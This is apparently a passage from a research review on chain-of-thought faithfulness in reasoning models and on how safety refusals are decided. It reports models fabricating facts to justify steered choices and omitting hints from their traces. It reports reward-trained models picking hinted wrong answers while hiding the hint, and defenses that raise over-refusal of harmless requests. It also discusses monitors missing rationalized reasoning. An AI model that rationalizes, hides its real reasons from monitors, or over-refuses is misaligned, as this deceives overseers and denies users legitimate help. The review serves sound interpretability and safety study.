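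The golf trace looks like rationalization, because the model changed a fact to suit the answer. But the largest group of traces was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the push grew stronger. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 200 traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

The researchers argue that answers contradicting the premises in the model's reasoning trace are evidence against the idea that steering works by changing the trace. If it did, the premises should have changed to fit the answers. They have not ruled out that steering changes the answer directly. To do that, they would have to stop steering before the model writes the answer, which they leave to future work.

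### How models account for a forced choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models with more success. They used 100 requests for each direction of push in each test. In their summary they put the share of changed decisions at between 7% and 79%, depending on the model and test. The strongest pushes gave these results:

| Model and test | Pushed towards a tool call | Pushed away from one |
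|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the changes probably did not come from general damage to the model.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered trace with the original and assigned it to one of six categories. Across both steered models and both tests, they agreed on the category for 161 of the cases in which steering towards a tool call had worked. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument, as in the "Baby Shark" trace.

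When steering made the model drop a tool call, the model rarely made up support for doing so. It did this in four of the 88 such cases on which the judges agreed. More often it deliberated at length, wavered, or argued smoothly for not acting. In one case, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model searched for one immediately. The steered model treated the missing state name as a problem, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked for more details.

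The difference makes sense because using the wrong tool requires a false assumption, while there is nearly always a true reason for caution. Refusing a request is more like not calling a tool. If refusals follow the same pattern, a model with an early verdict to refuse could defend it without writing anything false, but a model with an early verdict to comply with a dangerous request would more often have to invent an excuse, like those Yong and Bach found. A monitor that only checks facts could therefore miss a rationalized refusal.

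The salon trace may be partly right about why the model stopped. The added vector caused the change and does not appear in the trace. But the vector may have made the model more cautious, so that it looked for missing details, found one and stopped because of it. The trace would then be correct about the last part of the process.

This reading has some support, because the same pushes changed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its reasoning was switched off. In When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 29% of its decisions without a reasoning trace and 62% with one. If the push had fixed the decision at the prompt, writing a trace should have made little difference. The trace may have amplified the push by supplying arguments for the new decision, or the longer text may just have given the vector more tokens to act on.

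### From forced decisions to ordinary ones

Steering shows that a model can write a defense of a choice that researchers have imposed on it, but the share of steered traces that contain fabrications is not an estimate of the share in ordinary use. Experimenters choose the direction and strength of the steering, and often push the model away from an answer it would have gotten right. In ordinary use, an early verdict usually comes from something in the request, which the model can often cite truthfully.

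Changing a model's decision by adding a vector to its activations also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction to decide. A large vector may take the activations well outside their usual range. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, stronger steering more often produced text from which the researchers could extract no answer. A better test of an early verdict would be to remove the natural signal at the end of the prompt, without intervening during the trace, and see whether the verdict disappears. Researchers could also add the vector at the prompt and stop before the first word of the trace. If the model still defended the imposed verdict, steering during the trace could not be the explanation.

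In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observed a case in which nobody had altered the activations. Its researchers gave Claude a hard math problem with a wrong hint about the answer, and traced the computation inside the model as it wrote. Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer to produce a plausible argument for it, instead of following the logical steps. Suppose the last step of a problem is to multiply some value by 5, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. A model reasoning backwards would write down 0.8 for that value because 0.8 × 5 = 4, without calculating it from the problem.

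Anthropic's example is much closer to rationalization in ordinary use than steering is, since users do suggest wrong answers. The written steps also misstate where the number came from, and a reader could not tell this from the text if the arithmetic looked right. Anthropic says that Claude does this "on occasion" but does not give a rate. The model's target came from outside, in the hint. For a refusal, the target would have to be the model's own early verdict, which the example does not test.

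## Changing the prompt or the trace to test whether reasoning decides the outcome

Researchers can also test a model by changing its prompt or reasoning trace, without using its activations. If adding something to the prompt changes the answer, they know one cause of that answer and can check whether the trace mentions it. They can cut or alter the trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes two early studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the traces never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the reasoning. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

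### Hints that the trace leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, mention planted hints that influence their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the correct answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

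Traces that left out the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models did not omit the hints to save space. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would report more in it. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

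In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time in most test settings. Instead, it often made up an argument for the wrong answer. This is rationalization, but it does not require an early verdict. In one trace Anthropic published, the model first favored the correct answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one.

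Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, so the low rates for Claude and R1 are not typical of all reasoning models. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that was an earlier answer of their own (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them.

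The rates also depend on how the traces are judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 traces and found overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Young concludes that a single faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model.

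Zaman and Srivastava warn that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. A hint might make the model slightly more likely, at each step, to recall a fact that favors the hinted option. The facts in the trace would then have contributed to the answer, and the trace would omit only the reason they came up. The model would also have decided while writing the trace. Hint tests therefore provide evidence about what traces leave out, but little evidence about when a model decides.

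Anthropic points out that its questions did not require a trace. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down its real reasons. This limitation matters less for refusals, which don't require a trace either.

### Holding the trace fixed

The self-harm question was one of many prompts for which Yamaguchi and colleagues compared answers from the same trace and from different traces. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing test sets, and added 500 more borderline prompts because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Each of four models generated five traces per prompt and five answers after each trace, giving up to 25 answers per prompt.

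For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of all the compliance scores together, then the standard deviation among answers that followed the same trace. These are the averages over all prompts, with scores running from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
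| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation roughly in half in the two distilled models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Some reduction would occur even if the trace had no influence, because a group of five answers tends to vary less than a group of 25. If a model refuses in 24 of 25 answers and complies once by chance, the standard deviation of all the answers is about 0.20. The standard deviation within each trace's five answers averages only 0.08, because four of the five traces contain no variation. This effect could account for much of the drop in the first three models, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for it to explain.

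Individual prompts give stronger evidence. Every model had some prompts for which the answers split almost evenly overall but hardly varied after any given trace. If each answer were an independent coin toss, five traces would all produce five matching answers only about once in a million prompts:

$$\left(2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5\right)^5 = \left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.000001$$

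For these prompts, the trace must have affected the outcome, because nothing else differed before the model began its answers. But a finished trace often includes the verdict itself. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, may end its reasoning by writing that it must refuse. Holding the whole trace fixed shows that the answer follows what the model wrote, but not which sentence made the difference or whether the reasons before the written verdict led to it.

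### Finding the decisive sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence of a trace, then with the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish the trace and answer ten separate times. If the ten answers disagree after the third sentence but agree after the fourth, the fourth sentence probably settled the outcome.

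The experiment covered two models, with 32 prompts each. In the 8B distilled model, most of the disagreement disappeared early in the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it faded gradually as the trace went on.

To check the effect of the first sentence, Yamaguchi and colleagues started the distilled model's reasoning with various openings from its own traces and had it continue 15 times from each. Openings that meant nearly the same thing led to opposite outcomes. For one request to explain a crime, the average score was 0.00 after one opening and 0.98 after another. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the 7B model, which learned from the same teacher. They suggest that both models picked up associations between certain openings and certain outcomes from the teacher's traces, though they did not test the teacher itself.

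This verdict was early, since it was fixed within the first sentences, but it depended on a chance choice of words and was not fixed by the prompt. Later in a refusing trace, the model might write that the crime would hurt people. That is a sensible reason to refuse, and it may be part of why the model ever refuses such requests, but it does not explain why this run ended in refusal and another in compliance, since the request was equally harmful in both.

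The contrast between the two models may come from their training. The distilled model learned by imitating another model's traces, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce text that looks like deliberation but only partly works as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B learned through reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment. It is also more than twice as large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Much of the research on early verdicts relies on small distilled models, and if Yamaguchi and colleagues are right about distillation, its results may not apply to models trained in other ways.

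The sentence-by-sentence results also come only from prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected because the trace decided the outcome. The standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across all answers and at most 0.03 within traces. For most prompts, the outcomes varied much less, so the results do not show where in a trace a typical refusal is decided.

### How much changes after the first fifth

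*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* covers a broader set of prompts and attributes a much smaller role to traces. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. They chose difficult test sets because the models already refused nearly all requests in some standard ones. Four automated classifiers judged whether each answer was a refusal. Without added defenses, the models fulfilled between 26.5% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 86.9% (Qwen3-8B) of the harmful requests.

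The early signal at the first token of the trace (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95) holds within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones. A probe tested only on a mixture of the two could score well just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Within the harmful set, it has to distinguish the requests the model will refuse from those it will fulfil, though the topic of a request could still help it.

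The final responses mostly agreed even when the researchers cut the traces to their first fifth. The average disagreement was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.875 that coin tosses would have given. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point also changed little.

For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers with reasoning on and 32 with reasoning off, and recorded whether most answers in each condition were refusals. This majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. So for most prompts, the model would usually have reached the same verdict without writing a trace.

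However, a majority verdict can hide the influence of individual traces. If a model refuses 20 of 32 times with reasoning on and 20 of 32 times with it off, the prompt counts as unchanged, even if the trace decides the outcome in every run. The researchers partly addressed this by also measuring how much the refusal rate shifted. The overall picture stayed much the same, but a rate can also stay constant while traces decide individual cases.

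### Changes of mind in the text

Some traces appear to show a model changing its mind. It might note that a request could help a criminal, then consider that the user may be a novelist, and lean towards answering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested whether such passages affect the outcome. Three language models labeled every sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance at least once.

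For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after the passage and drew 100 final responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three quarters occurred when the outcome was already nearly certain, with at least 95% of the responses on one side. Of the passages that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction their words suggested.

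These figures probably somewhat understate the influence of the text. If a model refuses half the time, a passage that raises its refusal rate by ten percentage points would usually not produce a significant difference between two sets of 100 responses, yet the effects of several such passages could add up. The labels are also imperfect, since all three labeling models gave the same label to only 64.4% of sentences. But neither problem affects the finding that most switches came when the outcome was nearly certain.

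A monitor that read such passages literally would wrongly classify the model as undecided. These passages resemble the "performative" reasoning that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions.

### Fitting the two studies together

The two studies seem to disagree, since one finds that traces affect refusals and the other that traces change little. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the variation between traces from the variation that remains after a given trace. Suppose researchers sample several traces for one prompt and cut them all at the same point. Let $q_m$ be the share of refusals that follow trace $m$, and let $\bar{q}$ be the average of these shares. Then

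$$4\bar{q}(1-\bar{q}) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4q_m(1-q_m)\right] + 4\,\mathrm{Var}_m(q_m)$$

The left side is the total disagreement among all the answers to the prompt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports the first term on the right, which is the disagreement that remains once the text up to the cut is fixed. The last term is the disagreement that the text up to the cut accounts for.

All three terms are zero for a request for bomb-making instructions that the model refuses in every run. For the question about triggering thoughts of self-harm, three of the five traces always led to refusal and the other two always led to compliance. The average share of refusals is 0.6, so the total disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The disagreement left after fixing a trace is zero, and the last term is 0.96. The disagreement left after fixing the trace can't distinguish the two prompts on its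 own, although the trace decided the outcome only for the self-harm question.

Low disagreement after the first fifth of a trace could mean that the prompt settled the outcome or that the first fifth did, as single sentences did in the distilled model. A researcher could find out which by comparing traces for the same prompt. If different openings led to different stable outcomes, the openings settled the outcome.

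After the cut, Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its trace before answering, while the other study drew final responses directly from the shortened trace. Stable responses at the 20% mark show that the model has a firm answer if it stops there, but further reasoning could still have led it to a different, equally firm answer.

Both sets of results would make sense if the outcome is settled for most prompts and depends on the trace for a minority. For example, if half the traces led to each verdict on 9 of every 100 prompts, and the model always gave the same verdict on the other 91, the average standard deviation before fixing the trace would be 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is the figure for GPT-OSS-20B. Turning reasoning on or off could then change the majority verdict for only a few prompts, and a probe that identified the settled prompts would score very well.

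That probe would still fail on prompts where the trace decides the outcome. The activations over the self-harm question were the same in every run, so a probe that reads only those activations must make the same prediction for all five traces and would be wrong for at least two. The study behind the AUROCs used one answer per prompt, so its scores cannot show how many prompts could have led to either outcome.

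The real mixture is unlikely to be this simple. Many prompts with slight variation could produce the same average as a few with even splits. The two studies also used different prompts, and the distilled models varied much more than GPT-OSS-20B did. Even a small minority of prompts matters if it includes the borderline requests, where reconsidering could help a model most.

### Harder questions make the text matter more

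Experiments outside safety suggest which prompts belong to that minority. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the trace, deleted the rest and had the model continue from there. When the final answer became wrong, the error had usually carried through from the corrupted step. The table gives the share of continuations in which this happened.

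| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma was most accurate on the school mathematics and least accurate on the difficult reasoning, so its trace mattered more on questions that were harder for it. To check whether the kind of error explained the pattern, Jia and Mu changed numbers in easy and hard arithmetic. The wrong number carried through to the answer in 3.9% of the easy cases and 64.5% of the hard ones. Among MMLU subjects, which all use the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for obscure global facts.

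Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, all from Gemma. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model could explain, and the type of error for less than 1%. These shares compare the two factors and don't mean that difficulty explains nearly all the variation. The reported rate at which continuations followed the error is probably too high for the hardest set. Two human readers put it at 24% in a random sample, compared with 44% from the automated labels. Their rates for MMLU and school mathematics were 15% and zero, so the order stayed the same.

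Errors carried through more often when they came earlier in a trace, partly because more steps followed them. The rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way in and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way in. This pattern fits the finding that a few opening sentences can determine whether a model refuses.

The third row of the table is a reason not to apply the pattern directly to reasoning models. The distilled model, the only one of the three trained to write long reasoning traces, followed errors much less often, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. It may have learned to check its work. A low rate shows only that one wrong sentence could not override whatever else the model had learned or written. It doesn't prove that the trace is a by-product, since ignoring a false step can be good reasoning.

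Jia and Mu's results may be reconcilable with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic measured whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer, while Jia and Mu measured whether the trace itself affects the answer. A model that is unsure of an answer could be easier to sway with both a hint and a sentence in its own trace, so the trace could affect the answer and still be unfaithful because it leaves out the hint.

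### Strong beliefs before the trace

Difficulty may matter because it leaves a model without a firm answer before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this firmness directly. They had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions without a trace, and recorded the probability $P(A_i \mid Q)$ that the model gave to each of the $n$ options. They then calculated the normalized entropy:

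$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q)\log P(A_i \mid Q)$$

The result is 1 when the model assigns every option the same probability and 0 when it assigns 100% to one option. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.12.

Wan and colleagues looked most closely at Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions. When the model had a strong initial belief, it wrote shorter traces that mostly supported one answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. These traces were also more likely to reach the answer the model initially favored, even when that answer was wrong. Tetlock's participants wrote similarly one-sided notes after they had committed to a position.

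Most of this evidence is correlational, and some of it could simply reflect easy questions, which produce confident answers and may need only a short, one-sided trace. Wan and colleagues came closer to a causal test by giving one model a trace that another had written. They used only cases in which the trace seemed sufficient to support an answer that the reading model had not initially favored. A strong initial belief clearly limited the trace's influence. On the common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B adopted the trace's answer 50% of the time when its own belief was strong and 77.6% when it was weak. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 51% and 83.3%. Resistance was sometimes justified, since the other model's answer could be wrong.

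Neither study tested refusals. If refusals follow the same pattern, the trace should matter little for a plain request for bomb-making instructions and more for the self-harm question, where a model has good reasons both to answer and to refuse. The trace's influence would depend on how difficult the request seems to the model rather than how dangerous it is. A well-disguised harmful request might look easy and innocent, so the model would be confident that it should help, and a trace that mentioned the danger might not change its answer.

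## Experiments that change the training or the order of verdict and reasoning

The tests on prompts and traces used the early beliefs each model already had. A more direct test would train a copy of a model to reach its safety verdicts by the end of the prompt, before it starts reasoning, and then compare how accurately the copy and the original explain their decisions. A brief search found no such study. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* tests PreSafe for safety and reasoning ability but not for faithfulness. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary the safety training, the order in which a model gives its answer and its reasons, or the reward.

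### Nine safety defenses

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested nine defenses on the four models in which it had found early signals. Three of the defenses leave the model's weights unchanged and add text while the model reasons. An untrained version of SafePath starts every trace with the sentence about considering safety first. PSR stops the model every 32 tokens, asks it whether the text so far is harmful, and makes it rewrite the last stretch if it answers yes. SafeRemind inserts a question about possible harm when the model's uncertainty about its next word suddenly drops, which may mean it is settling on a decision.

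The other six defenses change the model's weights. STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-Act train the model on safety reasoning from other sources, while ThinkSafe uses safe traces the model wrote itself. STAIR and RAPO add preferences or rewards that favor safer reasoning. The table gives harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates for two of the four models.

| Defense | Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful compliance | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
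|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| SafePath, untrained | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-Act | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
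| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

None of the 36 combinations of defense and model lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 and SafeKey instead made GPT-OSS-20B far more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. Training on a small set of borrowed reasoning traces may have overwritten some of OpenAI's safety training.

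The study concludes that the defenses mostly trade one kind of error for the other, which may slightly understate ThinkSafe's benefit. Before ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of the harmful requests and 6.0% of the harmless ones. Afterwards it refused 69.1% and 44.6%, so the gap grew from about 7 percentage points to about 24. Some of that growth would occur in any model that refused almost nothing at first and then became more cautious, but Qwen3-8B may also have become a little better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

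The researchers also counted how often a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and how many of these switches significantly changed the chance of refusal. The three defenses that add text to remind the model about safety reduced these counts in 22 of 24 comparisons. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, both counts fell by more than 60% under all three defenses. The drops could be a side effect of more frequent refusals, since a sentence in the trace has little room to change the outcome when the model already refuses a request 99% of the time.

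The source of the training traces affected these switches as well as the early signal. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces and preserve the signal, reduced all kinds of switches. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from another source and weaken the signal, reduced the total number of switches but left most of those that affected the outcome. This is possibly because a model's own traces already fit its early leanings, so training on them preserves the link, while training on traces from another source partly breaks it.

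None of the six methods trains an early verdict the way PreSafe does. SafeKey has similar temporary heads, but the 0.11 drop in AUROC is an average over SafeKey and STAR-1, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the heads. The heads also read activations averaged over many tokens, while the study's probe read only the first token of the trace. R1-Act trains the most explicit written verdict, but the researchers left it out of this analysis because it had failed as a defense.

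We therefore can't assume that safety training makes verdicts come earlier. ThinkSafe and STAIR come closest to the result that critics of early verdicts fear, because the outcome stays readable at the start and the trace changes it less often. The study did not test whether the reasons in the traces were true, even for these methods.

### Answering before or after explaining

A simpler method is to ask the model for its verdict first. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave 75 models short questions about language and common sense. The models answered before explaining in one condition and after explaining in the other. The researchers then inserted a random adjective or adverb into the question and ran the model again. If the new word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

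One question described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the text did not settle this. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground. As in the stockings example, the explanation left out the real cause, in this case the added word "greyish", which seems irrelevant to the question.

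An explanation that copied the whole question would pass this test, because it would mention every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted how often explanations mentioned inserted words that had made no difference. They asked for explanations of various lengths and combined the two rates into an AUROC. A model that mentions everything scores 0.5, the same as one that mentions words at random. Within each model family, larger models scored higher on average across both orders.

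The models tended to be more confident in their answers when the explanation came first, so fewer of the inserted words had a moderate effect. This would be expected if the answers depended partly on the explanations.

These were ordinary questions, where hiding the reasons for an answer would have had little benefit, and the researchers changed the order through instructions rather than training. Still, the method would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could insert harmless words into borderline requests, find the words that change whether the model refuses, and count how often the trace mentions them before and after the model is trained to decide early. They would need a version of PreSafe that writes a trace before it refuses.

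### Traces written backwards from the answer

Training data can also put the verdict first. Developers often have a question and its answer but no reasoning to connect them, so they ask a model to write the reasoning. In safety training, they usually know which requests the model should refuse before anyone writes the reasoning traces.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a known answer shapes such a trace. They had Qwen3-4B write reasoning for general user questions that already had answers. One measure counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace, and another shows how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer. The third compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view. For each token $t$ in a trace of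 $n$ tokens, let $u_t$ be the entropy of the model's prediction when it cannot see the answer, and $v_t$ the entropy when it can. The measure is the average difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(u_t - v_t)$$

If two words are equally likely without the answer but the model is certain of one when it sees the answer, that position contributes 1 bit. A high average means the answer influenced the writing throughout.

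Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end removed some of the answer's words from the trace but made the trace depend more on the answer. They compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory that people who try not to think of something have to keep watching for it. The comparison helps describe the result, but the experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism causes it.

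Separating the plan from the content worked better and reduced all three measures. The model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then wrote the full trace from it. Models trained on data from a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on traces that hid the answer.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poorer results to the fact that the writer of the training traces could see the answer, while the student has to reason without it, so it learns a direct and confident style that fails when it doesn't have the answer. A model with an early verdict would have less of this problem because it already has an answer when it starts writing, and it might very easily learn to work backwards from that answer. Nobody has tested this with refusals. A trace that depends on a known answer also need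 not be false, just as a mathematician can work backwards from a theorem and still write a valid proof.

The result also suggests that developers can't fix rationalization by removing early statements of the verdict from their training data. The traces would look less like rationalization, but the verdict could still determine what they contain.

### How rewards shape the trace

Howe and Carroll trained models that learned to twist written principles in favor of rewarded behavior, which is one way reinforcement learning can produce self-serving traces. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and they trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They trained one model to recommend safe choices and another to recommend risky ones, then gave each model principles that favored the opposite. Both increasingly argued for the choices they had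 learned to recommend, so the distortion did not depend on the behavior being harmful.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the traces on a scale from 1 for genuine reasoning to 5 for fully motivated reasoning. One of the researchers checked 50 traces and gave 46 of them a rating within one point of Gemini's. A model with an early verdict could face a similar conflict between its training and its instructions, for example if a hospital tells it that staff may ask about lethal doses but its training still pushes it to refuse.

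Rewards can also make a trace irrelevant without making it dishonest. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained chat models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the trace, they cut the trace after each token and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $T$ is the length of the whole trace, the score is

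$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\left(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is zero if the model is equally sure of its answer throughout the trace.

For Qwen2.5-3B, this score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also had another model work out the answer from the trace, with and without the question. On 17 tasks, the trace became less sufficient on its own.

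To find out why, they trained the same model to answer without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The model had apparently learned to solve the first group without reasoning, and it was not rewarded for using its trace. Refusals may belong in the first group, since they don't require a trace either.

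Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the trace matter more. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they trained the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. The score ended at about 0.4 with 64 example traces, compared with about 0.05 with none. Adding the score to the reward also worked, and it did not lower accuracy.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used the same general kind of training on two models that already wrote long traces. A monitor read the traces, mostly to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. Its score was the share of influenced cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it cleared, so a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 70% would score 0.56.

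The scores improved most in the first 300 of 800 training steps. The best gain in that period averaged 0.17 for training on instructions with checkable constraints, 0.15 for a mixture of all the data and 0.06 for science questions. In the remaining steps, the mixture gained another 0.09, while the best score for training on mathematics was 0.04 below its earlier best. Because these figures compare the best checkpoints from each period, chance probably makes the early gains look somewhat larger than they were. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

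### Why the results on rewards differ

These studies measured different things. A monitor can learn from a trace that a hint influenced the answer even if the answer does not depend on the trace. Xiong and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Monitorability rose with attention from the trace and the answer to the prompt, and it tended to fall as attention from the answer to the trace increased. A trace could therefore describe more of what matters in the prompt while having less influence on the answer, which would fit both their findings and those of Yu and colleagues.

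Attention doesn't prove influence, however. Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer followed. Versions of Qwen3-4B that were easier to monitor were also more likely to follow the changed conclusion, which suggests that they relied more on the trace. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller distilled model.

The starting model probably also affects the results. Yu and colleagues began with chat models, while Xiong and colleagues began with models that had already learned to reason at length. The effect of the 64 example traces shows how much this preparation can change the outcome. Howe and Carroll also began with a chat model, but they created a conflict between its training and its instructions, which gave it something to rationalize.

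The most relevant finding for early verdicts is that rewarding correct outcomes does not make a model use its reasoning trace on a task it can do without one. If a developer trains a model to give an early verdict and then rewards correct refusals, the reward is unlikely to make the trace affect the verdict again. But the trace could still become more informative about why the model refused.

### Training traces to reveal more

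Some researchers train for informative traces directly. The method of Anwar and colleagues, which rewards traces for predicting their own outputs, works as follows:

1. The model writes several traces for the same prompt and an output after each.
2. The method calculates how likely each output is after its own trace and after every other trace in the group.
3. Each trace earns a reward for how far its own output stands out:

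$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

4. The method caps the highest rewards, so that training concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the traces.
5. A constraint limits how far the model's outputs, given a prompt and a trace, may drift from those of the original model.

Here $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ after its own trace, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average probability after all the traces in the group, including its own, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the output's probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If its probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero.

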